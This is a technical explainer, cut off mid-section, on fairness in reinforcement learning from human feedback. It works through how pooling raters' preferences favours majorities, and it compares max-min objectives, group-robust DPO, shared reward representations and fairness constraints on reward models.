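# Fairness in reinforcement learning from human feedback: max-min objectives, fairness constraints and their cost in compute

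## How human feedback trains a model, and whose preferences it averages

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters compare answers in pairs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI made the method widely known in 2022 with its InstructGPT models, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems. Developers now use it alongside other training, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

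RLHF usually combines all raters' judgments into one score. When raters disagree, the fitted score generally favours the preferences of those who supplied more of the ratings. The model can also learn prejudices from the ratings in this way. Researchers have proposed four kinds of remedy: training for the worst-off group, constraining the score to treat groups alike, maximising average welfare or serving groups separately, and leaving training unchanged but correcting the answers afterwards. Most of these change some step of the RLHF pipeline, so the debate over them is hard to follow without knowing what each step does.

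### From comparisons to a trained policy

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built InstructGPT from GPT-3, a model that had learned only to continue text from the internet. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is called the reference policy. A policy is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

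In the second stage the contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. On these pairs they trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number r. The link between the numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

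Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability that a rater picks A depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it. That difference is the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks A. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

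The third stage is the reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to raise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives an answer and the probability the reference policy gives it, averaged over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree, and β (beta) sets how heavily any difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on answers like those the reference policy produces. Its scores are unreliable for very different answers, and without the penalty the policy would end up producing strange answers that happen to score well.

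This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

for prompt x and answer y, where π is the trained policy, π_ref the reference policy, and Z(x) the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Every answer starts from its old probability and gains or loses by a factor exponential in its reward. Because the reward is divided by β, a small β makes small differences in reward count for a great deal.

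Rafailov and colleagues then ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)])

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy itself to make the recorded choices probable under it, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. It is simpler than RLHF and needs less compute, but it aims at the same optimum from the same data. Pooling the raters therefore has the same effect on a DPO policy as on a reward model.

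### What a single reward makes of disagreement

Suppose group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons and prefers A to B with probability p(u). In the pooled data, raters then choose A with frequency

p = Σ η(u) p(u)

If p is the fraction of comparisons that favor A and the reward model gives A the probability q, its average loss on this pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = p. The best-fitting single reward therefore averages the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the comparisons. A group that makes up a third of the public but none of the contractors who make the comparisons has weight zero. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe this averaging as implicit, since nobody chose it as a rule for settling disputes. Their own method trains for the worst-off group.

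About 40 contractors supplied the feedback for InstructGPT, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. To check whether the result carried over to other people, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four-fifths of the raters and tested them on the remaining fifth. The models predicted the held-out raters' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters in the training set. The drop is small, but all of these raters had come through the same hiring process.

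Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B nine times in ten, and the other 20% prefer B nine times in ten. The pooled preference for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the fitted reward gap is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, which matches neither group's preferences. Fitted separately, the groups would have reward gaps of +2.20 and −2.20, with a size-weighted average of 1.32. This differs from the pooled gap because the logistic function relating rewards to choices is nonlinear, so averaging choices is not equivalent to averaging rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that populations with different average rewards can produce identical pooled choices.

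The next step trains a policy on that reward. With two possible answers, the closed-form solution multiplies the reference policy's odds on A by (0.74/0.26)^(1/β).

| β | A's share, reference policy uniform | A's share, reference policy nine to one for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 47% |
| 0.1 | above 99.99% | 99.97% |

At β = 1 and with a uniform reference policy, the model gives each answer as often as the pooled raters would choose it. At β = 0.1 the minority's answer almost disappears, even where the reference policy strongly favoured it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the general form of this result for both RLHF and DPO. They report that practitioners typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the bottom row is at the mild end of the usual range. They calculate that at β = 0.1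 an 80/20 split of preferences becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%.

Pooling determined which answer was ahead, and optimisation then made the model give that answer almost every time. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) stress the second effect, and call its extreme form preference collapse. They show that it can occur even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. With no penalty, a 51/49 split is enough to make the model always give the majority's preferred answer. Real training runs stop short of the exact optimum, so the table shows the direction of the effect and does not predict its size. But Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early only softens the effect, because the target itself is skewed.

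Rafailov and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving variety, while Slocum and colleagues blame it for the loss. Both are partly right, because any penalty keeps more variety than none, but the usual strengths keep very little. Raising the strength, β, recovers variety but also ties the policy more tightly to the reference policy. Slocum and colleagues therefore split the penalty into one term that rewards variety and another that holds the policy near the reference. With the first term at strength 1 and a uniform reference policy, their method would leave A at 74% in the example.

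Whether 74% is desirable depends on why raters disagree. Rafailov and colleagues give the case of a misconception that half the population believes; a model should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers. Amplifying the majority view reduces noise when raters make mistakes about a shared standard, but it suppresses some raters' preferences when they want different things. Slocum and colleagues found that their method did best somewhere short of exact proportionality, and they suggest noisy ratings as one reason.

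Ordinary comparison data cannot distinguish these cases. If everyone has a mild preference for A and chooses it 74% of the time, the pooled choices look the same as those from the 80/20 population with its two firm camps. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one rater, to save money. Repeated judgments from the same people, or labels for each rater's group, would help, and most methods designed to protect minorities need data of this kind.

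Some developers collect several judgments per pair and keep only the majority verdict. This gives the larger group more influence even before the reward model is trained. With three raters drawn at random, the 0.74 in the example rises to 0.83.

With more than two answers, the one most raters prefer doesn't always earn the highest reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard preference learning combines differing raters' preferences by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. Suppose 55% of raters rank A over C over B, and 45% rank C over B over A. A beats each alternative 55% of the time, so it scores 55%. C beats A 45% of the time and B every time, so it scores 72.5% and earns the highest reward, although most raters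 prefer A. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, which can protect a minority from an answer it detests. The rule can also favour bland answers. The Borda result implies that raters who understand the rule have a reason to misreport their preferences.

### Two meanings of fairness

The literature uses "fairness" for two different concerns, and papers that pursue one sometimes cite papers on the other as rivals.

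The question of whose preferences count belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. The 80/20 example is one such problem. Ouyang and colleagues raised this concern about their own method, writing that matching the average rater may be undesirable. For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, they wrote, developers may want to give more weight to raters from that group.

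The other concern is whether a system treats people or topics from different demographic groups alike. It comes from algorithmic fairness, a field that developed around classifiers in areas such as credit and criminal justice. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, apply it to reward models. Their examples include an educational chatbot whose advice may depend on a student's age but should not depend on gender, and a prompt asking whether Alice or Bob is better at maths. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, tested whether reward models give the same average score to expert-written abstracts from eight academic fields, treating each field as a social group. All eight reward models they tested showed statistically significant differences. The test assumes that the abstracts are equally good across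 fields, which is debatable. Song and colleagues state that the fairness of MaxMin-RLHF comes from social choice theory and differs from the kind they measure.

If every group of raters shares a prejudice against women in mathematics, reweighting the raters will not remove it. Conversely, a reward model could score text about every group identically and still reflect the preferences of only one small circle of contractors.

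The two traditions also tend to use different machinery. Work on algorithmic fairness often adds a fairness constraint, a limit on how far some measured quantity may differ between groups. Choi and colleagues enforce theirs with Lagrange multipliers. In simplified form, training solves

min over reward models, max over λ ≥ 0, of: prediction loss + λ × (amount by which the gap between groups exceeds the limit)

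The multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalizes the gap between groups. While the gap exceeds the limit, λ rises and training narrows the gap, making the reward model somewhat less accurate. Once the gap is within the limit, λ can fall, and if it reaches zero, training optimizes accuracy alone. A max-min objective instead maximizes the lowest group score, with no limit to satisfy, so training keeps shifting weight towards whichever groups are doing worst.

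In the 80/20 example the two approaches can agree. One quantity that Choi and colleagues equalise is the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer a person preferred. On this measure, the pooled reward scores 0.69 for the majority group of raters and 0.31 for the minority. If the reward model has no information about who is asking, the only way to make these scores equal is to set the reward gap to zero, so that each group scores 0.5. Maximising the lower of the two scores gives the same result.

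A max-min objective and a strict equality constraint can favour different models when one group is easier to serve than the other. Suppose one model makes errors on 10% of group 1's cases and 20% of group 2's, and a second model makes errors on 22% of both. The equality constraint rejects the first model and accepts the second, which is worse for both groups. The max-min objective chooses the first. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) proved the general result for prediction models: when training minimises the largest group error, no group has a higher error than it would in any solution that makes all the errors equal. Looser constraints reduce the problem, since one that permits a gap of ten points would accept the first model. A max-min objective has a different weakness, because changes in the better-off groups' results don't affect it as long as the worst-off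 group's score stays the same. Diana and colleagues therefore also offer a relaxed version, which minimises the overall error while using Lagrange multipliers to keep every group's error at or below a chosen level.

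## The case for training for the worst-off group

Developers usually release one model to everybody. Learning each group's preferences separately does not settle how that model should answer when the groups disagree, so someone has to choose a rule for combining them. Chakraborty and colleagues use an egalitarian rule from Amartya Sen's work on social choice, under which a society should make its lowest individual utility as high as possible. Applied to groups of raters, the rule selects the policy whose lowest group score is highest, regardless of how many people are in each group.

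Pooling everyone's comparisons is itself an aggregation rule, and it can discard information that a better rule would need. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers. Half of a population values A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. The pooled comparisons are even on every pair, so a single reward fitted to them gives the compromise B the same score as the two extremes. A policy trained on that reward may by chance settle on A or C, which leaves half the population with nothing. A developer who keeps the group labels can see that B gives everyone 1/2. However, a policy that tosses a coin between A and C also gives both halves 1/2 on average, so the egalitarian rule ranks it equal to always answering B. The rule would rank B higher if B were worth slightly more than 1/2 to each half.

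*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) sets out a family of rules between the average and the minimum, with one adjustable parameter. At one setting the rule is utilitarian, and towards the other extreme it approaches leximin, which raises the lowest score first and uses the next-lowest to break ties. Leximin would take account of the better-off groups, which plain max-min ignores, but most of the algorithms below use plain max-min, which is easier to optimise.

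### What the impossibility theorem proves

Chakraborty and colleagues support the egalitarian rule with a theorem about how much a distinctive group loses from pooling. They measure the diversity between two groups by the total variation distance between their preference distributions. For a single pair of answers, A and B, this is the difference between the shares of each group that prefer A. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other prefer A, the diversity is 0.8.

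They assume that the reward is linear: the model represents each prompt and answer by a vector of features, of length at most D, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Write φ for the weights that fit the pooled data and φ(u) for those that fit group u alone. Lemma 1 puts a floor under the distance between them:

‖φ − φ(u)‖ ≥ ε × (1 − η(u)) / (4D)

As before, η(u) is group u's share of the comparisons. The quantity ε measures how much the group stands out. It is the diversity between u and some other group j, minus the largest diversity between j and any group except u.

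The pooled preference is an average in which group u has weight η(u), so the other groups pull it away from u's own preference by at least ε(1 − η(u)). The predicted probability of a choice moves by at most 4D for each unit of change in the weights. To cover the distance in preferences, the weights must therefore differ by at least that distance divided by 4D. (The constant is generous. For one pair of answers, D/2 would do, which makes the floor eight times higher.)

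In the earlier 80/20 example, the pooled preference for A is 0.74, which is 0.64 from the minority's 0.1 but only 0.16 from the majority's 0.9. Each distance is the 0.8 gap between the two groups multiplied by one minus the group's share of the data, so the minority's is 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) and the majority's is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8). A group's floor rises as its share of the data shrinks, but the effect soon levels off. A group with 1% of the comparisons has a floor only 24% higher than an equally distinctive group with 20%. The floor also rises in direct proportion to the group's distinctiveness.

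The lemma requires ε to be positive, which isn't true for every group. Suppose three groups choose A 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. For either outer group, ε is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. For the middle group, ε is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the lemma doesn't apply. In the proof, Chakraborty and colleagues define the "minority" as the group furthest from the others, whatever its size.

Theorem 1 carries the result from rewards to policies. Let F(u, π) be group u's average reward under policy π minus the KL penalty. The alignment gap is the difference between F for the policy that suits group u best and F for the policy that ordinary RLHF produces. The printed theorem reads

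alignment gap ≥ [λ / (64 β² L D²)] × ε × (1 − η(u))

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features and L limits how fast log-probabilities change with the policy.

The formula does not quite follow from the proof. In Appendix E, Chakraborty and colleagues bound the gap by the square of the reward mismatch and then substitute Lemma 1. They square the 4D, which gives the 16 inside the 64, but leave ε(1 − η(u)) at the first power. Squaring that term too weakens the bound, and in the 80/20 example the last factor falls from 0.64 to 0.41. The derivation also drops the normalising term log Z. As a result, when two reward functions differ only by a constant, the inequality gives a positive gap between their best policies, even though those policies are identical.

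The qualitative conclusion survives, because the gap has an exact form. Write π(u) for group u's own best policy. Its closed-form solution lets one replace the reward in F by β log[π(u)/π_ref] plus a constant, and for any policy π the terms collapse to

alignment gap for group u = β × KL(π ‖ π(u))

This gap is zero only if π is the policy the group would choose for itself. When two groups have different best policies, no single policy can close the gap for both, so the max-min policy can only change how the total gap is divided between them. The gaps below are for the 80/20 example, with a uniform reference policy and each group's rewards centred on zero.

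| Policy | β | A's share | Gap for the 80% | Gap for the 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 1 | 74% | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Max-min | 1 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Pooled reward | 0.1 | above 99.99% | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| Max-min | 0.1 | 50% | 1.03 | 1.03 |

A single reward can produce the max-min policy, so Chakraborty and colleagues are too broad in calling Theorem 1 an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF. *MPO* (2025), a paper on combining policies trained for different preferences, shows that MaxMin-RLHF amounts to RLHF on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights set to the worst case. That sum is itself a single reward. In the 80/20 example, the weights are one half each. The theorem is an objection only to the particular weights that pooling uses.

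### Sorting the raters and training for the lowest group

To use other weights, a developer has to know each group's reward, but preference datasets seldom record which group each rater belongs to. MaxMin-RLHF therefore begins with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way of fitting a model when the group labels are missing. The developer fixes the number of groups in advance and starts with one reward model for each. The procedure assigns each rater to the reward model that makes all of that person's recorded choices, taken together, most probable. It then retrains each reward model on the comparisons of the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

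Suppose the two reward models already match the two camps in the example. If a rater picks A twice and B once, those choices have probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under the first model and 0.009 under the second, so the procedure puts the rater in the first camp. It would misplace 10% of raters with one comparison each, 2.8% with three and 0.9% with five.

All of this depends on knowing which comparisons come from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, when comparisons are anonymous, no method in a broad class, which includes most practical methods, can reliably estimate how much reward differences vary between people. Two comparisons labelled by the same person are enough to estimate that variance. A second verdict from each rater also distinguishes the two firm camps from a population that mildly prefers A, because a rater who judges two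 similar pairs gives matching verdicts 82% of the time in the camps and 62% in the mild population. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews related work on DPO, which concludes that binary choices may not provide enough information to separate hidden groups and recommends richer feedback.

Even when the sorting works, the procedure finds the division that best explains the choices. That division may separate people who like short answers from people who like long ones, and be unrelated to any group a fairness advocate had in mind. The procedure may also put a very small group into a larger cluster, because splitting the majority in two can explain more of the data. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the dataset records each rater's group, and they take the list of groups and their weights as given. Group membership then matters morally in the later aggregation,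 and the developer has to defend the choice of groups openly.

With the group rewards r(u) in hand, MaxMin-RLHF trains for

max over π of { min over u of [average of r(u) under π] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

In each round, the current policy writes answers, every group's reward model scores them, and the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score. It then uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, to update the policy once towards that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty. A different group may have the lowest average in the next round.

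If the policy in the 80/20 example starts out favouring B, the majority scores lower, and the updates raise the share of A. Somewhere past 50%, the minority becomes the lowest-scoring group and the updates reverse. The policy stays near an even split, but with a fixed step size it can keep oscillating around it. Chakraborty and colleagues give no proof that the loop converges.

### Weighting the groups inside DPO

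Ramesh and colleagues bring the worst-group idea to DPO, which has no separate reward model to consult. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) they attach the group's identity to the prompt, as a number or a short description, and then minimise the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over π, max over α, of: Σ α(g) × DPO loss of π on group g's data

The weights α(g) are non-negative and sum to one. For any fixed policy the maximum puts all the weight on the worst group, so the sum equals that group's loss. Writing it this way turns training into a game between the policy, which lowers the weighted loss, and the weights, which move towards groups where the loss is high. (Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their general method GRPO, but the same letters usually stand for an unrelated algorithm, group relative policy optimization.)

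Each step of the algorithm draws one comparison at random from the whole dataset. Say it comes from group g, which has N(g) of the N comparisons. With step size s, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight:

α(g) ← α(g) × exp[s × (N/N(g)) × loss]

and rescales all the weights so that they again sum to one. Then it changes the policy to lower the loss on the comparison it drew, in proportion to the new weight times N/N(g).

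Suppose there are 80 comparisons from one group and 20 from another, both groups' weights start at 0.5, and s is 0.1. The algorithm draws a minority comparison with a loss of 0.5, meaning the policy gives the preferred answer a 61% chance of winning. The factor N/N(g) is 100/20 = 5, so the minority's weight becomes 0.5 × exp(0.1 × 5 × 0.5) = 0.642. Rescaling makes it 0.642/1.142, or about 0.56. The policy update for this comparison is then 2.8 times as large as in ordinary DPO.

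A majority comparison with the same loss would have raised the majority's weight only to 0.516. But majority comparisons are four times as common, so equal losses leave the weights balanced on average. A lasting shift happens only when one group's losses stay higher than the other's. The printed algorithm omits the minus sign before the loss, so a literal implementation would reduce the weight of groups with high losses. The objective that Ramesh and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper makes the intended sign clear.

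A convergence proof shows that the error in the worst-group loss has an upper bound proportional to 1/√T after T steps, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The proof requires a convex loss, which holds for log-linear policies, where training adjusts only the final layer of the network. It does not cover training all the layers of a language model. It also applies to the average of the parameters over the whole run, but the algorithm returns the final parameters.

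Training for the worst-off group becomes a different problem when the prompt identifies the group. MaxMin-RLHF trains one policy that gives everyone the same distribution of answers, so the groups have to compromise. A policy that sees the group can favour A for the majority and B for the minority, which removes the conflict in the 80/20 example. Ramesh and colleagues similarly prove that the policy that solves the worst-group problem also solves the ordinary problem for every group, so they obtain the same loss whether they apply the worst-group rule to the reward or to the policy.

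With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ordinary DPO on the same labelled prompts could also satisfy every group. The weights matter when training would otherwise neglect a group because it has little data or its preferences are hard to learn. Ramesh and colleagues accept this, and expect no significant advantage where groups have similar amounts of data and preferences that are similarly hard to learn. They also offer a setting that trades worst-group loss against average loss. The system needs to know a user's group when it answers, so the guarantee doesn't cover users who don't disclose theirs.

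### Borrowing data from the other groups

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group, so the smallest group gets the least accurate one. This undercuts the egalitarian aim where it matters most, because the policy may be trained on a poor estimate of what the minority wants. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz address this in *SharedRep-RLHF* (2026) by having the groups share most of the reward model.

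They again assume a linear reward with d features. Where MaxMin-RLHF estimates d separate weights for every group, they write group u's weights as

θ(u) = B × w(u)

B is a d-by-K table shared by all groups, with K usually much smaller than d. Each column stands for a trait that raters might value, such as brevity or correctness. The K numbers in w(u) add up to one and measure how much group u cares about each trait. Training fits B and all the w(u) together on everyone's comparisons.

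With a separate reward model for each group, the estimation error is at most of order √(d/N(u)), where N(u) is the number of comparisons from group u. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a bound of order √(d/N) for a shared model, where N is the number of comparisons in the whole dataset. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the shared model's bound is ten times smaller than the bound for the minority's own model.

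Taken literally, this bound is too strong, because it would apply equally to a group that supplied no comparisons, even though nothing in the data could reveal that group's w(u). A more cautious reading keeps most of the benefit, since the model can learn the shared traits from the whole dataset and the group's own data then has to determine only the remaining K − 1 numbers. With two shared traits and 768 features, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the minority's comparisons need to determine one number instead of 768.

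Sharing helps only if the minority's tastes are a blend of traits that can be learned from the rest of the data. A preference that no other group has must also be represented in B, but B is learned mostly from other people's data. So the method works better for a small group whose values overlap with the majority's than for the highly distinctive group for which Theorem 1 of MaxMin-RLHF gives the highest floor.

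Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that, for every group, the policy from their estimator beats the one from separate reward models by a margin that stays positive as data accumulates. The theorem applies only when the two policies differ, and the margin is proportional to the probability of the rarest prompt, which is tiny for a language model. They also assume that every reward in the permitted class distinguishes clearly between the answers to at least one prompt, but the class as they define it includes a reward of zero everywhere, which doesn't distinguish between any answers.

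The paper's other main result concerns how much data the max-min objective needs. Part of the requirement is the same as for ordinary RLHF and grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. The max-min objective adds a second part because the data must also identify the worst-off group. This part grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest difference in entropy between that group's best policy and any other group's. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over answers. Halving Δ multiplies this part by sixteen. In the 80/20 example, each group's best policy splits 90/10, so Δ is zero and no finite amount of data is enough for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

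Zhong and colleagues use a similar shared structure but keep a separate margin of uncertainty for each group's reward. Their pessimistic policy maximises the lowest welfare consistent with those margins, which discourages it from exploiting errors in a reward model. They assume that raters answer honestly, but a max-min rule gives groups some reason not to, because training favours groups that appear dissatisfied. They cite later work showing that methods like theirs are sometimes vulnerable to strategic answers.

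### Can anyone say which group is worst off?

Only differences in reward affect the predicted choices, so adding 3 to every reward in one group's model can change which group has the lowest score without affecting how well the model fits the data. This objection applies to all methods that compare rewards across groups, and more data cannot remove it.

Adding a constant to one group's rewards can change the max-min policy, even though the reward models still fit the raters' choices equally well. In the 80/20 example with rewards centred on zero, the majority values A at 1.10 and B at −1.10, and the minority has the reverse. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the max-min policy gives A half the time. Adding 3 to the majority's rewards makes them 4.10 and 1.90. The minority's score can't exceed 1.10, so it is always the lower one, and max-min training serves only the minority, which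 reduces A's share to 10%. Adding 3 to the minority's rewards instead raises A's share to 90%. The published MaxMin-RLHF loop compares the groups' raw average rewards and has no step for putting them on a common scale.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, extend the objection. They study the case in which an observer infers people's rewards from their actions. Even the scale of those rewards is unknown, because doubling a reward leaves the best course of action unchanged. Economists and philosophers have long doubted that utilities can be compared between people, and Alamdari and colleagues conclude that a rule for combining preferences should not depend on such comparisons. The problem is slightly less severe in RLHF, because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the size of reward differences by inferring larger differences from more consistent choices. But a group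 may choose consistently because the question is easy for it rather than because it cares more.

One reply is to measure every group's reward from a common starting point, such as the reference policy's score for that group. Any constant added to a group's reward then cancels, and the worst-off group is the one that gained least, or lost most, from training. Mukherjee and colleagues note that their results still hold if one shifts the value functions by a fixed vector, as earlier theoretical work does. That vector could be the reference policy's average features.

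A second option is to measure each group's outcome against the best it could have had. The shortfall is the group's regret, and constants added to its reward cancel here too. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) develops this approach for prediction in general and extends it to unseen groups from the same wider population. For language models, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes MinMax-DPO, which builds on an EM procedure for inferring types of rater and then picks the policy that minimizes the largest regret across those types.

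These baselines remove the arbitrary constant but do not lead to the same policy. In the 80/20 example with β = 1, they give:

| What counts as zero for each group | A's share, reference policy uniform | A's share, reference policy nine to one for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common: majority's rewards raised by 3 | 10% | 1% |
| The average of its rewards for A and B | 50% | 50% |
| Its score under the reference policy | 50% | 10% |
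| Its score under its own best policy (regret) | 50% | 15% |

If the reference policy already favours B, measuring from that policy leaves it unchanged, because any move towards A makes the minority worse off than before. Any bias the model had before RLHF becomes the standard of fairness. Using regret allows a small move towards A. Setting the average of the two rewards to zero ignores the reference policy and gives an even split. The comparisons are the same in all four rows, so choosing between the rows requires a judgment about what it means to be badly served.

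Group-robust DPO's loss depends only on differences in reward, so the constants cancel, but its losses are still not directly comparable across groups. If a group's raters split evenly on every pair, no policy can bring their loss below 0.69, whereas the minimum is 0.33 for a group that splits nine to one. The algorithm may therefore keep adding weight to the evenly split group even when training cannot reduce its loss any further. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss would fix this and make the method a form of minimax regret.

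Mukherjee and colleagues reply to the objection mainly by restricting the reward class. They acknowledge that preference comparisons identify each group's reward only up to an added constant, which can differ between groups, but argue that their linear form narrows the possibilities enough to make rewards comparable across groups. The restriction does give rewards definite values, provided no combination of features can act as a constant. But the zero point then depends on how the network happens to represent text, and it is hard to see why a group's welfare should depend on that. One of their lemmas identifies the worst-off group as the one whose best policy has the highest entropy. Adding 3 to a group's rewards doesn't change that entropy but can change which group is worst off, so the lemma can hold only if the reward class excludes such shifts.

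Another option is to give every group's rewards the same range. Alamdari and colleagues rescale each person's reward so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. *APPA* (2026), which adapts RLHF to groups whose data stays in separate places, likewise scores each group from 0 to 1 on every test question before it reports the lowest group average. However, if a group barely minds which answer it gets, rescaling makes its small stakes look as large as everyone else's.

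Alamdari and colleagues use the rescaling only for convenience, because their rules require only each person's ranking of the possible policies. They measure how highly someone ranks a policy by the fraction of all policies that the person likes less, which stays the same when the rewards are shifted or stretched. One of their rules, quantile fairness, selects a policy that everyone ranks above a certain fraction of the others. Another lets any x% of the people veto x% of the policies. Computing these fractions requires measuring volumes in the space of policies, which is feasible for small decision problems but much harder for a language model because it has so many possible answers.

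Other work applies the worst-group idea to pairwise choices instead of rewards. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) does this for ranking models on leaderboards. It selects a lottery over models that does as well as possible in head-to-head preferences under the least favourable weighting of the subpopulations, within a set distance of their estimated shares. As that distance grows, the objective moves from near the average towards pure max-min. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead derives welfare guarantees within each group from its pairwise comparisons, so different groups' utilities do not need to be on the same scale. Pairwise choices are a problem for an egalitarian because they record which answer a person prefers but give little information about how badly the other would serve them.

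## The case for fairness constraints on the reward

During RLHF the reward model scores every answer the policy produces, so any bias it has learned from raters affects every step of training. Choi and colleagues argue that developers should remove bias in the reward model, where human judgments become a training signal. Their method, Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO), trains the reward model under a limit on how differently it may treat demographic groups.

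Choi and colleagues find the alternatives to fairness constraints weaker. Filtering or rebalancing the comparisons before training is expensive, and balanced data doesn't guarantee a balanced model. Corrections after training typically move the threshold at which a score counts as a "yes" but leave the underlying probabilities unchanged. RLHF depends on those probabilities, because the size of a reward gap determines how far the policy shifts towards the better-scoring answer. Choi and colleagues therefore want a reward model that ranks answers correctly, gets the strength of preferences right and is fair between groups.

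*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) also traces unfairness to reward learning. In a controlled setting without rating noise, averaging preferences left a gap of 15.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-aligned groups. Separating the preferences during reward learning reduced the gap to 9.6 points. This result supports that explanation, but the method is closer to MaxMin-RLHF's separate reward models than to a fairness constraint.

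### Three criteria and what they equalise

FARO treats reward modelling as classification. For each comparison, the reward model is right if it gives the higher score to the answer the person preferred. The reward model assigns that recorded choice a Bradley-Terry probability p.

Each comparison also comes with a sensitive attribute S, which should make no difference, and an unrestricted attribute U, which may. In the earlier school chatbot example, S is the student's gender and U is the student's age. S can also describe someone mentioned in the prompt. The reward model may take these attributes as input, work without them, or use a language model to infer them from the prompt.

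**Demographic parity** limits the difference between any two groups i and j in their average p:

|E[p | S = i] − E[p | S = j]| ≤ γ

In ordinary classification, this criterion applies to decisions. A bank, for example, would have to lend to the same share of men and women, whatever their repayment rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) notes the objection that this can permit blatantly unfair choices about individuals. In FARO, the "positive outcome" is agreement with a recorded choice, so the criterion requires equal accuracy across groups. The school chatbot's reward model would have to predict girls' preferences as accurately as boys'.

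**Equalized odds** comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which lets a prediction depend on group membership only through the true outcome. Among borrowers who would repay, the bank must approve the same share of each group, and likewise among those who would default. A perfect predictor always passes. FARO's version is

|E[p | S = i, Y = y] − E[p | S = j, Y = y]| ≤ κ, for y = 0 and y = 1

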